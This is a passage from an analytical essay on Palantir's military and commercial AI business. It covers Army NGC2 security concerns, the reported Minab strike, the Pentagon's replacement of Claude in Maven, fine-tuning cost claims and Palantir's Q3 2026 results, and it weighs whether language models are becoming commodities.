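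Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks.

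Army officials told reporters that by August 2026 the Army was scanning and reviewing every application before admitting it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During recent testing, monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it automatically. Such screening and monitoring improve on running unassessed software, but outsiders still can't tell from this account whether a user without the right clearance could open secret files, or whether a log would now record the attempt.

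Palantir's role has since grown. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry to provide NGC2's shared data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). If access controls fail again, Palantir will find it harder to attribute the failure to other companies' applications.

### The strike in Minab

A system with perfect permissions can still contain inaccurate data. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The records used for the strike were reportedly out of date, and a correction reportedly existed but wasn't linked to the official database. Reports also point to the military's reliance on Maven.

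The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so the public record doesn't establish how the error got through or how much Maven contributed to it. Relying on Maven also doesn't necessarily mean a language model chose the target.

If the reports about the correction are right, the failure resembles the out-of-date stock figure in the 500-unit example, with far worse consequences. A well-maintained ontology might have shown the correction to the people planning the strike, but only if somebody had linked the two sources. Otherwise the software can confirm that an officer had the authority to approve a strike, and log the approval for later investigators, without warning anyone that the record they are all using is wrong.

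A stricter rule could reduce the risk by having the software block any proposed strike unless somebody had recorded a check of the building against recent images. That would prevent people from skipping the check, but not from misreading the images. Even if the record were correct and the rules allowed the strike, people would still have to decide whether the strike was right.

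## Are language models interchangeable, and who earns the money?

In 2026 the US government ordered the military to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, while the Palantir software around it stayed in place. This was close to a real test of Karp's claim, because Maven users had to do the same work with other companies' models.

### Taking Claude out of Maven

Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and the talks broke down. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan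 and Barton, 2026). Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, until the end of August.

SpaceWar cites several US media reports that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran that weekend, after the order to stop, and was still using it days later.

In Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, published on the day of the letter, two people familiar with Maven said that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Karp told CNBC on 12 March that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would "probably" work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). The remark is strange given his claim that models are commodities, but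 he may have meant the military products, since Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Accounts of how quickly the Pentagon moved off Claude don't quite agree. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

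The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, adds that the Pentagon missed its August target because Claude was in several systems. The Spanish version, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026), says the military used Claude through Maven and has "now" had to move to other models, which sounds more recent than "months ago". Both timings could be roughly right if Palantir moved most of Maven early and some workflows moved later.

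On 11 October, Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has an obvious reason to say so, because Palantir supplies Maven, and Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, has an obvious reason to call the change "great". Neither gave error rates or working times from before and after the switch, so although the Pentagon managed without Claude, it's hard to know how well.

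### What took the time

Changing the model itself was apparently quick. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". This fits the design of Palantir's software, which keeps permissions and rules outside the model.

The work around the model was slower. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each integration separately, and every replacement had to pass security reviews before anyone could use it on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Prompts that people have refined for one model may also work worse with another.

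People who have worked with a model for months learn which of its answers need a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. For example, if Claude tended to confuse dates, an analyst might check every date and miss that the replacement had confused two villages. People could easily claim "no operational impact" despite this sort of harm, because nobody would notice it at the time.

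This supports part of Karp's argument. Palantir could replace the model in months, and most of the difficulty was in the integration, which Karp says is the valuable part.

But the Maven switch was a fairly easy test. Kahn described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent working on its own, and said it had no connection to weapons. It's easier to find a second model that summarises reports well than one that can carry out a long task without going wrong. The Pentagon also switched because it was ordered to, so we can't tell from this episode how many buyers would change models when the price goes up, as buyers of a commodity do.

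The reason for the switch also fits poorly with the commodity claim. The Pentagon objected to the conditions attached to Claude, not its price. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting. After a backlash from staff and the public, it added surveillance guardrails like those Anthropic had asked for. So labs sell on different terms, and those terms can change. The government can also remove a supplier suddenly, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

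### Better, faster or just different

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". He said the models had "different attributes depending on the mission". Buyers don't draw such distinctions within a commodity, such as wheat of the same grade. The comparison may have been unfair to Claude, since the users were probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that had not been upgraded since the ban.

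Michael also thought that, apart from its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because soldiers would have had worse tools if that model had fallen behind the best ones. He said the leading model changes every month, and "maybe every week".

If that's right, models differ at any given time, but no lab keeps its lead for long. A buyer who can switch freely gets the best model most of the time. This claim is weaker than Karp's, but I suspect it's the one most customers care about.

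It also better explains Palantir's sales. Sankar told CBS that the ability to choose and switch models has been driving the company's commercial growth. If models were interchangeable, that ability would be worth much less, because customers would have no reason to match models to tasks, though they might still want it as protection against a price rise or a ban. Palantir benefits when models differ enough that customers want to choose between them, but not so much that any one model is indispensable.

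### What a 95% saving means

Language models can get cheaper in two ways. The price of a given level of ability can fall, so that a job that needed last year's best model now runs on a small one, or the price of the newest and best model can fall. Karp's claim requires buyers to stop paying extra for the best model, and the first kind of price drop doesn't guarantee that. The price of a given level of computing power has fallen for decades, but chips haven't become commodities because enough buyers still pay extra for the latest ones.

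Palantir's best evidence is about buyers who stopped using a frontier model, at least for one task. On the results call of 2 November, Taylor said that the defence contractor L3Harris had fine-tuned open models on its own data. In under 48 hours, one of them outperformed the frontier model L3Harris had been using and cut costs by 95%, according to the automated transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

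Taylor called the results preliminary and didn't say what the task was, or whether the costs included training, the machines and Palantir's own fees. Companies also choose which success stories to present on these calls, so they would be unlikely to mention a customer whose fine-tuned model did worse than the frontier model.

Taylor's other example was Nvidia, which got its smallest open model to outperform its largest "by a large gap" after further training. Nvidia can retrain the small model on a single chip in a couple of hours. The improvement suggests that training on the right examples can matter more than size for a narrow job. It isn't much evidence about the frontier labs, because both models were Nvidia's own.

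Even if the L3Harris result is accurate, one customer's result on one task doesn't show whether models are commodities. It means that a sophisticated buyer had been paying twenty times more than it needed to. That gap may be about to close, as it would in a commodity market. Or buyers may pay for frontier models because they have plenty of other work, such as long or unfamiliar tasks, that a small fine-tuned model does badly. The better test is whether labs can keep charging a large premium after cheap models have caught up on the work that most customers do.

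Cheaper models may not make AI much cheaper for the customer, either. Taylor mentioned a global athletic company that went from a $1.6 million pilot to a contract worth about $21 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the company also spends $2 million a year on tokens. Cutting the token bill by 95% would save $1.9 million, or about 8% of the combined $23 million. The company would then most likely look to its Palantir contract for further savings.

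### Palantir's record quarter

Palantir is making money. The table combines figures from Gerut's *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | about $1.18 billion | $2.31 billion | 96% |
| US commercial revenue | $397 million | $984 million | 148% |
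| US government revenue | $486 million | $953 million | 96% |
| Revenue outside the US | about $295 million | about $373 million | about 26% |
| Total contract value | about $2.75 billion | $2.92 billion | 6% |

Palantir's adjusted operating income, which leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, was $1.43 billion, or 62% of revenue. The company also spends very little on equipment, while other companies pay for the data centres. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash and its capital spending was $22 million, according to The Information.

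The margin gives Karp some support. Palantir's adjusted costs for the quarter were about $880 million, including staff, any payments for models, and everything else. So the labs can't be receiving more than 38% of Palantir's revenue, and they probably receive far less. However, some customers may pay the labs separately, which these figures wouldn't include.

Palantir's US government revenue also nearly doubled in a year when it had to remove Claude from Maven. Whatever the switch cost, Palantir doesn't seem to depend on any one lab.

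But none of this shows that models are commodities. Consultancies have earned good money for decades by installing SAP's business software, and SAP has earned good money from the same customers. An integrator and its supplier can both prosper if each has something that is hard to replace. We'd expect Palantir's results if models were commodities and integration was scarce, but also if both were scarce and companies were spending heavily on each.

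To tell the difference, we'd have to look at the margin a lab earns on running a model once rivals have released one as good. Overall losses wouldn't show that the model was a commodity, because a lab could lose billions training its next model while still earning a wide margin on every token it sells. Fast-growing revenue wouldn't settle the question either, since sales of a commodity can also grow quickly.

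Palantir's revenue in Europe and Asia grew by only about a quarter, even though customers there can buy many of the same cheap models. Something else must therefore explain much of the American boom. Palantir's standing with the US government may have helped sales at home, or foreign buyers' worries about depending on the company may have held back sales abroad.

The weakest number is total contract value, which counts everything customers commit to pay over the life of contracts signed in the quarter. Palantir signed about $1.26 of contracts for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.33 a year earlier. The drop could be an early sign of slower growth. It could also mean that customers are signing shorter contracts, since a five-year deal at $10 million a year counts five times as much as a one-year deal at the same annual price. One very large contract can also distort a quarter. Palantir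 forecast growth of about 88% for the next quarter, so any slowdown hasn't reached revenue yet.

### Could integration become the commodity?

Karp's argument assumes that models get easier to replace while integration stays hard, but the opposite could happen. Vellante (2026), in *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI*, describes two camps among analysts. One expects the frontier labs to dominate business software because their research, computing power and sales volume will outpace everyone else's. The other thinks the labs lack trust and knowledge of how companies work, and that most of the value lies in context specific to each business.

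OpenAI and Anthropic have already expanded beyond selling tokens into design tools, legal work, healthcare operations and drug discovery, according to Barchart's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says Frontier AI Labs Will Steal Your IP*. To sell these products, they have to connect their models to customers' data, which is Palantir's business.

An anonymous US official told Vincent that they can do in 20 minutes, with the Claude subscription they pay for at home, what takes four hours on government systems. The military's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, also offers frontier models, but the official can't build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and the models differ as well as the tools. Still, it fits Karp's view that a capable model is much less useful when it isn't connected to anything. But it is also a problem for Palantir, because the official got those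 connections from a lab's own product, without an ontology.

An inbox is much easier to connect than a factory, but better models should make the harder jobs cheaper too. AgentOnto already drafted and corrected its own ontology. If a model can do most of the mapping, companies will need fewer expensive engineers to build an ontology. Palantir would save money, but so would every competitor, and customers would have more suppliers to choose from.

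Fine-tuning has the same problem. If L3Harris really needed less than 48 hours to beat a frontier model, then fine-tuning isn't very difficult, and other companies can sell it.

Palantir answers that the fine-tuning depends on the work done before it. Taylor quoted Nvidia as saying, "We couldn't have started this process until we built the workflows in Palantir." A rival that offered only the training would have no records of decisions to train on. That's reasonable, but those records belong to the customer, and any system that logged decisions well could produce them.

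Palantir's other answer is sovereignty. This gives it a real advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, since each wants customers to use its models, but less of an advantage over the big cloud providers, which also sell models from several labs.

Mark Giarelli, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, called the ontology "differentiated and hard to reproduce today", but said that because models are advancing so fast, Palantir's "growth may normalize beyond the next decade". This is a mild warning, since it puts the slowdown about ten years away. Barchart also reports a worry among investors that better models could eventually replace the integration layer altogether.

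Maven suggests that this might take a while even if the technology is ready. The Pentagon needed months to remove a model that mostly summarised information. Removing Palantir would take longer, because the Pentagon would have to rebuild the ontology as well as repeat the security reviews and retrain users. Palantir could therefore keep its customers for years after somebody builds a better or cheaper ontology.

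Gerut puts Palantir's market value at $430 billion, about 50 times the revenue the company expects for 2026. That price makes sense only if integration stays scarce and profitable through many more generations of the models that might make it easy.
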